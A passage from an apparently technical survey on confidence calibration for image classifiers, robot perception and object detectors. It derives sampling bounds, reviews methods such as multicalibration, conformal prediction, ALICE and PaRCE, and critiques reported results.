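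| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Grouping loss after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | Renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | Renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | Renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| AlexNet | Renditions | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Large | Snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
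| ConvNeXt Large | Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ViT L-16 | Ordinary | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Isotonic regression, fitted on half of the same test images, reduced the calibration loss of all these networks to 0.000 but hardly changed the grouping loss. For ConvNeXt Large on renditions, the remaining grouping loss of 0.060 means that an image's chance of being classified correctly typically differs from its calibrated score by at least 0.24. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that the regions partly reflected how realistic an image was and what kind of rendition it showed. At the same score, networks did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

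Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than their positive results, because a lower bound near zero may mean either that there is no grouping loss or that the tree did not separate the images that differ. Mixing conditions can also hide differences. When each image had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random, the bound for ConvNeXt Large was 0.016, about half the value for snow alone. They suspect that opposite effects of different corruptions cancel out.

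### Sampling error in every bin at once

The intervals drawn earlier around each point of a calibration curve apply to one bin at a time and rely on an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is valid for any true accuracy and any number of images. Take n independent predictions from one bin with true accuracy a, and let Y_i be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 otherwise. By Markov's inequality, for any λ > 0,

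$$P(\hat a-a\ge\varepsilon)\ \le\ e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,E\Bigl[e^{\lambda\sum_i (Y_i-a)}\Bigr]$$

Because the predictions are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n separate expectations. Each is at most exp(λ²/8), since Y_i lies between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, exp(−2nε²), and allowing for errors in the other direction doubles it:

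$$P(|\hat a-a|\ge\varepsilon)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With B bins, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/B, so that the chance of a failure anywhere is at most δ. Setting 2exp(−2nε²) equal to δ/B and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10 bins of 100 images each and 95 percent confidence in all ten at once, the margin ε is √(ln 400 / 200), or about 0.17. With 1,000 images in each bin, it is about 0.055. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

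These margins are wide because they must also hold for an accuracy of 0.5, where chance has the largest effect. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound that accounts for the observed variance. For a bin with 1,000 images and an observed accuracy of 0.99, it gives a margin of about 0.03 instead of 0.055, but with 100 images it gives 0.23, which is wider than Hoeffding's.

The derivation assumes that the bins were fixed in advance, but equal-count bins take their boundaries from the data. The only earlier general proof for such bins required separate images for setting the boundaries and for measuring the accuracies. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that this separation is unnecessary. Given the boundary scores, the other images in a bin behave like independent draws from that bin, so the same formula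 holds with n reduced by one.

Gupta and Ramdas also calculated how many calibration images histogram binning with ten bins needs for a new image's score to be within 0.1 of the accuracy at that score with 90 percent probability. The older proof required about 17,500 images. Theirs requires 1,500, or 2,900 if all ten bins must be within 0.1 at once. On a data set of credit defaults, 500 examples were enough in practice. For 90 percent confidence in all bins, they suggest 5 bins with 1,000 images (a margin of at most 0.12), 10 bins with 5,000 images (at most 0.08) or 22 bins with 20,000 images (at most 0.06).

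### Calibrating many groups at once

One answer to the day and night problem is multicalibration, which requires calibration, within a small tolerance, for every group in a chosen collection as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so the collection could include night images, images with rain, and images with both. It must be possible to determine from the input whether an image belongs to a group, because the correction depends on it.

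A simple procedure finds a group and a score at which the average score differs from the accuracy by more than the tolerance, then shifts the scores of those images by the difference. In the example, night images move from 0.9 to 0.81 and daytime images from 0.9 to 0.99. A correction for rain may then disturb the one for night, so the search continues until no gap exceeds the tolerance. It must end because each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of images shifted times the squared gap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proved that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

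Checking more groups only modestly increases the number of images needed per bin. For a margin of 0.055, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1,000 images in each of 10 bins with a single group, and about 1,500 in each of the 200 combinations of group and bin with 20 groups. Small groups increase the total much more, because few randomly drawn images belong to them. If a group makes up 1 percent of the images and its scores spread evenly over ten bins, each of its bins receives one image in a thousand. Filling them takes about 1.5 million randomly drawn images, or 15,000 if images can be collected from that group directly.

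The guarantee covers only the listed groups. If "night" is on the list but "backlit pedestrians at night" is not, scores for those pedestrians can still be badly wrong. Listing every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 groups, and many would have hardly any images.

### Which calibration maps can have a guarantee

Hoeffding's bound also applies to the outputs of histogram binning, because each is the observed accuracy of a bin. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas asked which other maps can have a distribution-free guarantee, one that holds for every classifier and every data distribution. They considered two-class problems, which include predicting whether a classifier's label is correct.

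A map that always keeps different scores different provably cannot have a useful guarantee of this type. Platt scaling, beta calibration and, with two classes, temperature scaling are all such maps. The reason is the same as for single images. When scores vary continuously, hardly any two images share one, so the data can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.5 at every score from an accuracy that jumps erratically between 0 and 1. If such a map were guaranteed to be within ε of the true accuracy with 95 percent probability, whatever the distribution, ε would have to be at least 0.225, no matter how large the calibration set.

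This limit does not apply to histogram binning, which gives many images the same score, so one can count successes among them. Isotonic regression also merges scores, so the proof does not rule it out. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of calibration, possibly after Platt scaling or another smooth map.

The importance of this result depends on how plausible the worst case is. A real classifier's accuracy is unlikely to jump between 0 and 1 as the score moves from 0.8001 to 0.8002, and smooth maps beat binning in the large CalArena comparison described earlier. But the result shows that the success of smooth maps depends on an assumption about the shape of the accuracy curve. Binning needs no such assumption, but its guarantee is coarser. With a single bin, 150 images are enough to bring the score within 0.1 of the overall accuracy with 90 percent confidence,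 but every image then gets the same score.

### High accuracies and rare errors

A system that acts on its own may need labels that are right 99.9 percent of the time. If the true accuracy were only 99.9 percent, the chance of seeing n correct predictions in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To support a claim of at least 99.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, a run without errors has to be long enough to make this chance at most 0.05:

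$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\ \approx\ 2{,}995$$

Showing an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent therefore takes about 3,000 independent predictions without an error. With one error, it takes about 4,740. In general, the number of error-free predictions needed is about 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so an accuracy of 99.9999 percent takes 3 million. Hoeffding's bound is unsuitable here because it does not account for how little the outcomes vary when errors are rare, and would require about 1.5 million predictions for 99.9 percent.

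Only predictions with the score in question count. If a tenth of all images score 0.999 or more, 3,000 such predictions require about 30,000 labelled images. The model must also be considerably more accurate than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A model with an accuracy of 99.99 percent makes no errors in 2,995 predictions 74 percent of the time, while one with exactly 99.9 percent does so only 5 percent of the time. The labels must be reliable too, because a few annotation mistakes in 3,000 images can look like model errors or hide real ones.

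### Video frames are not independent

A 100-second clip recorded at 30 frames per second contains 3,000 frames. Labeling them all correctly is very weak evidence that a classifier is 99.9 percent accurate, because successive frames show nearly the same objects in the same light through the same lens. If the classifier labels one frame correctly, it will probably label the next one correctly too.

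The Hoeffding derivation and the calculation for rare errors are both valid only for independent outcomes. The first splits an expectation into a product of n factors, and the second multiplies n probabilities. Dependence between frames does not bias the curve, because the expected value of an average is the same with or without independence, but it makes the observed accuracy much less certain.

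To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose each clip has m frames, the outcomes of any two frames in a clip have correlation ρ, and different clips are independent. The variance of the observed accuracy is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent frames. With ten clips of 300 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 30.9, so the 3,000 frames determine the accuracy about as precisely as 97 independent images would.

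Multiplying the error probabilities implied by calibrated scores over successive frames goes wrong for the same reason. Suppose the vehicle misses a pedestrian only if the classifier is wrong on three frames in a row, each with a score of 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But all three frames come from the same time of day. In the day and night example, the chance of three errors is ½ × 0.01³ + ½ × 0.19³, or about 1 in 290, even if the errors are otherwise independent. If the error is caused by the pedestrian's dark coat, which is visible in every frame, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

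Multiplying scores can also be too pessimistic when errors are dependent. Multiplying ten scores of 0.9 gives a 35 percent chance that all ten labels are right, but the true figure in the example is 51 percent because errors cluster at night. For a decision based on several frames, calibrating a single score for the whole sequence is better. The score could predict whether the system recognises the pedestrian in time, and the sample size would then be the number of separate encounters. Collecting the same number of data points takes many more hours of driving, but they are much closer to independent.

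### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is often proposed as an alternative to calibrated scores. It outputs a set of labels instead of one label with a probability, and guarantees that the set 𝒞(X) for a new image X contains the true label Y with a chosen probability:

$$P\bigl(Y\in\mathcal C(X)\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Gupta and colleagues note that a variant called split conformal prediction achieves this for any classifier and any distribution. With 999 calibration images and a target of 90 percent, the method computes 1 minus the softmax score of each image's true class, which is large when the classifier gave that class a low score. It then sorts these values and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15. An easy image may get the set {person}, and a blurred one {person,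 animal}.

The proof uses only the rank of the new image's value. If the new image is exchangeable with the 999 calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The value is therefore among the 900 smallest with probability 0.9, in which case the set contains the true label. The softmax scores need not be calibrated. Poor scores make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

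The 90 percent is again an average over images. If daytime and night images are equally common, prediction sets that contain the true label for 99 percent of daytime images and 81 percent of night images satisfy the guarantee. Barber and others, cited by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, show that a guarantee for every single input is impossible and propose guarantees for subgroups as a compromise. The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With continuous scores, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for sets of 999 images and about 3 percentage points for sets of 99.

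The guarantee also doesn't give the accuracy of the sets with only one label, which a vehicle can act on most easily. If 600 of 1,000 images get a single label and the larger sets for the other 400 always contain the true label, all 100 misses allowed by the guarantee could fall among the single labels, which would then be right only 83 percent of the time. A calibration curve for the single labels would show this directly.

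Exchangeability is a slightly weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution, but driving data often violate it. If the calibration images come from summer and the new image comes from winter, the new image's rank is not equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Successive video frames also violate exchangeability, because their order matters: a frame resembles its neighbours more than it resembles frames from an hour earlier. Picking one random frame from each journey makes the calibration images exchangeable with a random frame from a new journey of the same kind, but a thousand calibration images then require a thousand journeys.

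## Competency scores for image classifiers and robots

A classifier trained on pictures of empty lunar terrain will also label a picture of an astronaut, often with a softmax score near 1. If the calibration set contains no astronauts either, a calibration map fitted to it cannot correct that score. Competency scores are meant to solve this problem. They multiply the classifier's confidence by an estimate of how familiar the image is, so an unfamiliar image gets a low score even when the softmax score is high.

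### The definition and its lower bound

The competency of a classifier on an image X is the probability that its prediction is correct, given that image. This is the quantity Q from the discussion of grouping loss, which nobody can observe for a single image. Write D for the event that X is in-distribution and D̄ for the event that it is OOD. The law of total probability splits competency into two terms:

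$$P(\text{correct}\mid X)=P(\text{correct}\mid X,D)\,P(D\mid X)+P(\text{correct}\mid X,\bar D)\,P(\bar D\mid X)$$

The training data contain no information about how often the classifier is right on OOD images, so the last term is unknown. It can't be negative, however, and dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid X)\ \ge\ P(\text{correct}\mid X,D)\,P(D\mid X)$$

The bound is exact when the classifier is always wrong on OOD images, for example when they show a class for which it has no label. Otherwise it is too low. Suppose an image is equally likely to be in-distribution or OOD, and the classifier is right with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The competency is 0.775 but the bound is 0.475, so a score equal to the bound is conservative but not calibrated.

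The probability P(D | X) also depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose an image has a feature that is 20 times as likely in OOD images as in in-distribution ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the image is in-distribution is 0.83 if 1 percent of all images are OOD, but 0.05 if half of them are. The two scores below, ALICE and PaRCE, don't use the percentage of images that are OOD. They replace P(D | X) with a measure of how typical the image is, so the product is only an estimate of the lower bound and can exceed the true competency.

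### ALICE

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define competence more broadly, as the probability that the error of a prediction is below a tolerance δ. The user chooses δ and the measure of error, which can be the negative log-likelihood or simply 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Their score, ALICE, is

$$\hat P(D\mid x)\ \sum_{c}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{error}<\delta\text{ if the true class is }c\bigr]\ \hat P(c\mid x,D)$$

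The indicator **1** is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With the right-or-wrong error, only the predicted class meets the condition, so ALICE is the estimated probability of that class times the familiarity of the image.

Rajendran and LeVine estimate the class probabilities with a logistic regression trained on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. To estimate familiarity, they fit a normal distribution to the activations of each class and compute the new image's Mahalanobis distance from each class, which scales distance by the class's spread in each direction. For each class, they calculate the share of training images that are farther from the class than the new image is, and they use the largest share as the familiarity estimate.

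As described, this share counts all training images, including those of other classes. With ten equally common and well-separated classes, a typical image is closer to its own class than half of that class's images and all the images from the other nine, so its familiarity is about 0.95. But an unusual image just outside one class still gets about 0.9. Familiarity is low only for images far from every class.

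Rajendran and LeVine first tested how well ALICE ranks predictions, using average precision. This is the share of correct predictions from the top of the ranking down to each correct prediction, averaged over all correct predictions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's accuracy. They compared ALICE with the softmax score and with Trust Score, which compares an image's distances from the predicted class and from the nearest other class. With each prediction counted as either right or wrong, average precision for a VGG16 network with 54 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.871 for ALICE, 0.863 for Trust Score and 0.803 for softmax. Earlier in training, Trust Score sometimes scored slightly higher than ALICE.

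ALICE's advantage over softmax was much larger for bad models. For a support vector machine that labelled 15 percent of handwritten digits correctly, ALICE's scores had an average precision of 0.983, compared with 0.142 for the model's own confidence. Much of this gap probably comes from the logistic regression inside ALICE. A logistic regression on the same data was right 95 percent of the time, so ALICE could use a good classifier to find the errors of a bad one. In that situation, it would be better to label the digits with the logistic regression.

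The evidence for the familiarity factor is more convincing. Rajendran and LeVine trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers from SVHN. ALICE ranked the CIFAR-10 images above the house numbers with an average precision of 0.970, compared with 0.833 for Trust Score and 0.816 for softmax. Without the familiarity factor, ALICE's average precision fell to 0.500, which is chance level.

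They also drew real calibration plots, with ten bins of width 0.1, for several error measures and stages of training. They describe the scores as relatively well calibrated but give no ECE. They list the training set as CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the caption. The plots don't show whether the scores are calibrated on unfamiliar images, because the tests with house numbers measured only the ranking.

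### PaRCE

Sara Pohland and Claire Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, adapted this approach for robots in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024). They kept the lower bound and used logistic regression to turn Mahalanobis distances into the probability that an image is in-distribution. They then compared five ways of finding the regions of an image that lower the score. One of the two most promising used the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

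Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, use reconstruction loss for the score itself. The name stands for probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation. They train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and give its encoder the same architecture as the classifier, so that the loss indicates how well the classifier's features capture an image. On a holdout set they measure the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the loss for each class c, and assume that the losses follow a normal distribution. An image with loss ℓ then has this familiarity factor for class c:

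$$F_c=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell-2\mu_c}{\sigma_c}-z\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is an adjustable number shared by all classes. The competency score weights these factors by the softmax scores p_c and multiplies the result by the top softmax score:

$$\hat\rho=p_{\text{top}}\sum_c p_c F_c$$

If the classifier gives "person" 0.8 and "animal" 0.2, and the familiarity factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the weighted familiarity is 0.82 and the competency score is 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.66.

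For a class with a mean loss of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and z = 0, the familiarity factor is about 1 at a loss of 1.0, 0.84 at 1.8, 0.5 at 2.0 and 0.02 at 2.4. It is still high at 1.8, four standard deviations above the mean, because the formula subtracts the mean twice. Pohland and Tomlin subtract a threshold of μ_c + zσ_c from the new loss and compare the difference with the distribution of ordinary losses, which already has a mean of μ_c.

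This makes the factor more lenient for some classes than for others. If another class also has a mean loss of 1.0 but a standard deviation of 0.05, the factor doesn't drop to 0.5 until the loss reaches 2.0, which is 20 standard deviations above the mean. Setting z to −15 would lower that threshold to a more sensible 1.25. But for the class with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same z would give ordinary images a factor of practically 0.

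### Matching the mean score to the accuracy

Pohland and Tomlin use "calibration" to mean choosing z, to the nearest 0.05, so that the average competency score on the holdout set is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy there. A match between the two is called mean calibration. Every calibrated score has it, but many badly calibrated scores do too. Their "calibration curves" plot the mean score and the accuracy against z, which shows where the two averages meet but not how accurate the classifier is at each score. Pohland and Tomlin report neither a plot of accuracy against score nor an ECE.

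Scores can satisfy mean calibration even when less accurate predictions get higher scores. Suppose a classifier gives half the images a score of 0.99 and is right on 85 percent of them, and gives the other half a score of 0.81 and is right on 95 percent. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.90, so mean calibration holds. But the ECE is 0.14, the AUROC is 0.36, and a system that accepts only labels scored above 0.9 would keep the less accurate half.

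PaRCE's calibration step also works in only one direction. Every familiarity factor is at most 1 and the softmax scores sum to 1, so

$$\hat\rho=p_{\text{top}}\sum_c p_cF_c\ \le\ p_{\text{top}}\sum_c p_c=p_{\text{top}}$$

The competency score therefore never exceeds the top softmax score. If the classifier is underconfident on average, as some recent networks are, no value of z can raise the mean competency score to the classifier's accuracy.

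If the classifier is overconfident, z lowers the scores of ordinary images. For example, the class with a mean loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 might have a mean softmax score of 0.95 but an accuracy of 0.90. If the losses are normally distributed and unrelated to the softmax scores, the average familiarity factor has to be 0.947, which requires a z of about −2.7. The factor is then 0.99 for images with a loss of 1.0, 0.90 at 1.2 and 0.62 at 1.4. The correction mainly lowers the scores of images that are hard to rebuild, perhaps because they contain a lot of fine detail, even if their labels are no more likely to be wrong.

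A different problem arises when a classifier's mean softmax score already equals its accuracy. The average familiarity factor would then have to be 1, and almost any large z achieves that. In the same example, raising z from 0 to 5 changes the average factor on ordinary images by only 0.0002, far too little to detect on a holdout set. But for an unfamiliar image with a loss of 2.4, the same change raises the factor from 0.02 to 0.999. The calibration step therefore hardly constrains the score on unfamiliar images, which are the reason for having a familiarity factor. Applying temperature scaling to the classifier first, which would otherwise be sensible, could cause this problem.

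One remedy for the errors on familiar images is to treat the competency score as a raw score and fit a standard calibration map to it. Such a map can raise scores as well as lower them. Checking whether its output is right for unfamiliar images requires labelled examples of those images.

### Tests on lunar, speed-sign and park images

Pohland and Tomlin tested whether PaRCE separates correct labels from incorrect ones and from OOD images. They used three data sets:

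- Lunar: the training images show an uninhabited moon, and the OOD images also contain astronauts and buildings.
- Speed signs: the classifier learns German speed limits of 30 km/h and above, and the OOD images show 20 km/h signs.
- Park: the training images show forest and grass, and the OOD images show the area around a pavilion.

PaRCE was compared with eleven other scores, and the table gives the AUROC for four of the twelve. In the nearest-neighbour score, confidence depends on an image's distance from the most similar training images.

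| Data | Correct labels against | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Nearest neighbours | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Incorrect labels | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lunar | OOD images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Speed signs | Incorrect labels | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs | OOD images | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Park | Incorrect labels | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
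| Park | OOD images | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

PaRCE was very good at detecting astronauts and pavilions. On the lunar data, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the out-of-distribution images also flagged 8 percent of the correctly labelled ones, compared with 37 percent for nearest neighbours. On the speed signs, PaRCE had the same AUROC as the softmax score, so the familiarity factor added nothing measurable. A 20 km/h sign looks much like a 30 km/h sign, and the autoencoder probably reconstructs it just as well.

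On familiar park images, PaRCE was little better than chance at finding wrong labels, with an AUROC of 0.58. Multiplying the softmax score by familiarity seems to have made it worse, perhaps because the loss varies between ordinary images for reasons unrelated to errors. Temperature scaling did much better, at 0.87. Some of its advantage over plain softmax may come from undoing the rounding of scores to exactly 1, since with plain softmax, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the wrong labels also flagged every correct one. If so, PaRCE might also improve with temperature-scaled inputs.

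Pohland and Tomlin also report how well each score separates incorrect labels from OOD images, but the AUROC values for this comparison can't be right. For an ensemble on the lunar data, they give a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions) of 0.01. With a distance of D, the AUROC can be at most ½ + D − D²/2, which is 0.51 here, but they report 0.78. They may have compared the OOD images with all in-distribution images instead.

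In another test, they altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation and noise of familiar images. They grouped the alterations by whether the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was high (above 90 percent), medium (50 to 90 percent) or low (below 50 percent). PaRCE separated high from low with an AUROC of 0.83 on the lunar images, 0.87 on the speed signs and 0.87 on the park images. The best AUROCs among the other scores were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.70. Separating medium from low was harder, and PaRCE's AUROC on the park images was only 0.57.

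These altered images come closer to a test of calibration because they cover a wide range of accuracies. But Pohland and Tomlin report only that scores tended to be near 1 for high accuracy, near 0 for low accuracy and in between for medium accuracy, and they don't give a calibration curve. "Low" includes alterations that leave almost half the labels correct, so scores near 0 may be far too low for some of them, as one would expect from a lower bound.

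### Competency scores for regions

A robot can't choose where to drive from a score for the whole image alone, so Pohland and Tomlin also compute competency for parts of an image. An algorithm divides the image into segments, and a network fills in each missing segment from its surroundings. The reconstruction loss over that segment then replaces the loss over the whole image in the competency formula. The AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar pixels was 0.98 on the lunar data and 0.89 on the speed signs. It was 0.74 on the park data, where the best competing method reached 0.92. Pohland and Tomlin attribute the drop to the segmentation algorithm.

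A regional score is harder to interpret as a probability, because the classifier labels the whole image, so there is no prediction about a single patch of ground to be right or wrong. The score is easier to interpret as a measure of how familiar the patch looks. Familiarity is different from safety, since an unfamiliar rock may be harmless and a familiar crater edge can still be dangerous.

### A simulated lunar vehicle

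In *Parce*, a companion paper on navigation, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) used these scores to steer a simulated vehicle on the moon. The classifier was trained to recognise types of terrain, but its training images did not include the astronauts, habitat and ladders in the vehicle's way. The planner samples 128 possible paths, each covering the next six seconds, and projects them onto the camera image. It discards every path that crosses a region with a competency score below 0.8, then chooses the best of the rest. If no path remains, the vehicle backs up and turns. A simpler controller skips the path check and makes the vehicle back up and turn whenever competency is low.

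Six controllers each made ten trips in each of five scenarios, or 50 trips per controller. A trip counted as successful if the vehicle reached its goal in time, even if it had a collision on the way. The last column of the table is the average of the collision rates that Pohland and Tomlin list for the five scenarios.

| Competency scores used | Response | Successful trips | Trips with a collision | Collisions, averaged over scenarios |
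|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Overall | Turn away | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Regional | Turn away | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Regional | Choose another path | 88% | 8% | 16% |
| Both | Turn away | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% | 14% |

With both scores and path planning, the reported collision rate fell from 70 to 4 percent. But the results for the individual scenarios average 14 percent, or 7 collisions in 50 trials, and those of the other three controllers with regional scores don't match the summary either, so the summary's ranking of these four controllers is not reliable. The conclusion that collisions fell still holds, because 14 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 6 to 27 percent, is far below 70 percent. Of the 7 collisions, 5 happened in the scenario where the vehicle had to drive around both sets of ladders.

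The controller that used only the overall score had few collisions but reached its goal in 10 percent of trips, because the vehicle kept backing away from anything unfamiliar. Most of the benefit of competency scores here came from knowing which part of the image was unfamiliar.

Pohland and Tomlin say that their scheme keeps the probability of error below a user-set threshold. Their threshold of 0.8 would correspond to an error probability of at most 0.2, but they never counted how often regions or images scored above 0.8 led to an error. They also tested only this one threshold and fixed z using a 95 percent confidence value, without matching the mean score to the accuracy. The collision rate can't replace the missing error count, because it is measured per trip and some collisions happened because the obstacle was outside the camera's narrow field of view.

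A path's risk can exceed 20 percent even if the regional scores are perfectly calibrated. If a path crosses three regions and each is safe with probability 0.8, the chance that all three are safe can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how the risks are related. The planner uses only the lowest score on the path, which is the upper end of this range.

### Uncertainty wrappers

PaRCE's lower bound comes from dropping an unknown term, and the score has no margin for sampling error. The uncertainty wrappers of Michael Klaes and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, use a statistical bound instead. A wrapper surrounds an existing model without changing it. It uses a decision tree to group inputs by conditions such as rain or blur, and reports a cautious estimate of the model's error rate in each group.

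Suppose a group contains 300 independent test images taken in rain, and the model is wrong on 6 of them. The observed accuracy is 98 percent, but the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is about 96 percent, and the wrapper reports the bound. The method resembles PERFEX-I but adds a margin for sampling error.

The bound holds only for inputs from the population that supplied the test images, so a wrapper needs a separate estimate of whether the input is within the intended scope of use, which is as hard to obtain as P(D | X). However, the bound on the error rate within a group can be checked with ordinary test data, while there is no equivalent check for the choice of z in PaRCE.

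### Introspective perception

Another approach is to learn from the perception system's errors. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, built a robot that estimates distances with a pair of cameras. During training, a depth camera supplied the true distances, so the robot could label its own errors without human help. A network learned to predict from small image patches where the distance estimate would be wrong. A second model used the patches flagged as likely errors to predict whether the robot would fail, for example by colliding or by stopping for an obstacle that wasn't there.

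Here competence means the probability of getting from one point on a map to the next. The planner stores the probability of failure for each stretch of the map and updates it after each pass. With p_t for the probability predicted on pass t, and l₀ for the log-odds before any observation, the new log-odds are

$$l_t=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+l_{t-1}-l_0$$

The planner then chooses the route with the lowest expected time, including the time lost to failures.

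Rabiee and colleagues compared this with a planner that learns only from the failures it has experienced on each stretch. In simulation, the robot completed 97 of 100 tasks, compared with 83 for the other planner. A real robot completed all 11 tasks in a maze and all 20 on a large office floor, while the comparison planner completed 73 percent and 80 percent. The predictions were therefore useful for choosing routes, but Rabiee and colleagues did not test whether the predicted probabilities matched the frequency of failures.

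Calibration matters here because the update formula compounds errors. Suppose the initial probability of failure is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.2 on each of three passes. The stored probability rises to 0.2, then 0.86, then 0.99. That would be justified if the predictions were calibrated and each pass supplied independent evidence. But if the same shiny wall causes the same prediction every time, the later passes add almost no evidence, and the planner may avoid a stretch where the robot would fail only one time in five.

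In simulation, the model correctly predicted more than 70 percent of failures of each type. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data. Reconstruction loss might flag such cases as unfamiliar. A model trained on past errors is better suited to predicting failures caused by a wall that looks ordinary but regularly produces wrong distances.

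## Object detectors, segmentation and vision-language models

An object detector returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a class and a confidence score. A box almost never fits an object exactly, so its fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and annotated boxes divided by the total area the two cover. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated object of the same class is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Each object can match only one box, so a second box around the same pedestrian counts as wrong.

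### The overlap threshold changes the curve

Suppose an annotated pedestrian is 50 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The IoU is 40/60, or 0.67, so the detection is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. Now suppose that of 100 boxes scored 0.9, 90 have an IoU above 0.5 but only 60 have one above 0.75. The point for these boxes lies on the diagonal of the calibration curve for the 0.5 threshold, and 0.3 below the diagonal of the curve for 0.75.

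Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, measured this effect on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with annotated objects. When they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, the average gap between score and observed correctness rose from 19.2 to 32.5 percent for the Faster R-CNN detector and from 11.7 to 26.1 percent for the R-FCN detector. The boxes and scores were the same in both cases, so readers can interpret a calibrated detection score only if they know the threshold.

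A fixed IoU threshold is also stricter for small objects. A sideways error of 2 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.90 for a person 40 pixels wide, but only 0.33 for one who is 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that IoU fails as a test of correctness for tiny people in infrared drone images, and replaces it with a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

Calibration also depends on the annotations. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that some detectors performed better on KITTI, a set of driving images, after missing annotations were added, presumably because correct detections had been counted as wrong. A calibration map fitted to the incomplete annotations would make the scores too low.

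### Missed objects

If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and a detector returns 50 boxes scored 0.9, of which 45 are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 but misses 55 pedestrians. Its precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 90 percent, while its recall, the share of objects it finds, is 45 percent. Deleting half the boxes at random would leave the expected calibration curve unchanged but raise the number of missed pedestrians to about 77.

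Küppers and colleagues calibrate scores against precision because a missed object has no box and so no score to correct. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends measures that also cover the network's background predictions, but computing these measures requires more than the final list of boxes.

Lowering the detector's score threshold can reduce misses without affecting calibration. If this adds 40 boxes scored 0.25 and 10 of them are right, those scores are calibrated too, and the number of missed pedestrians falls to 45. Recall must therefore be measured separately at the threshold the vehicle will use, preferably by distance and lighting. With 100 independent pedestrians, an observed recall of 45 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 35 to 55 percent.

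Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, report calibration together with the localisation-recall-precision error, or LRP, which penalises misses. With N_TP correct boxes, N_FP wrong boxes and N_FN missed objects, the version that uses 1 − IoU as the location error is

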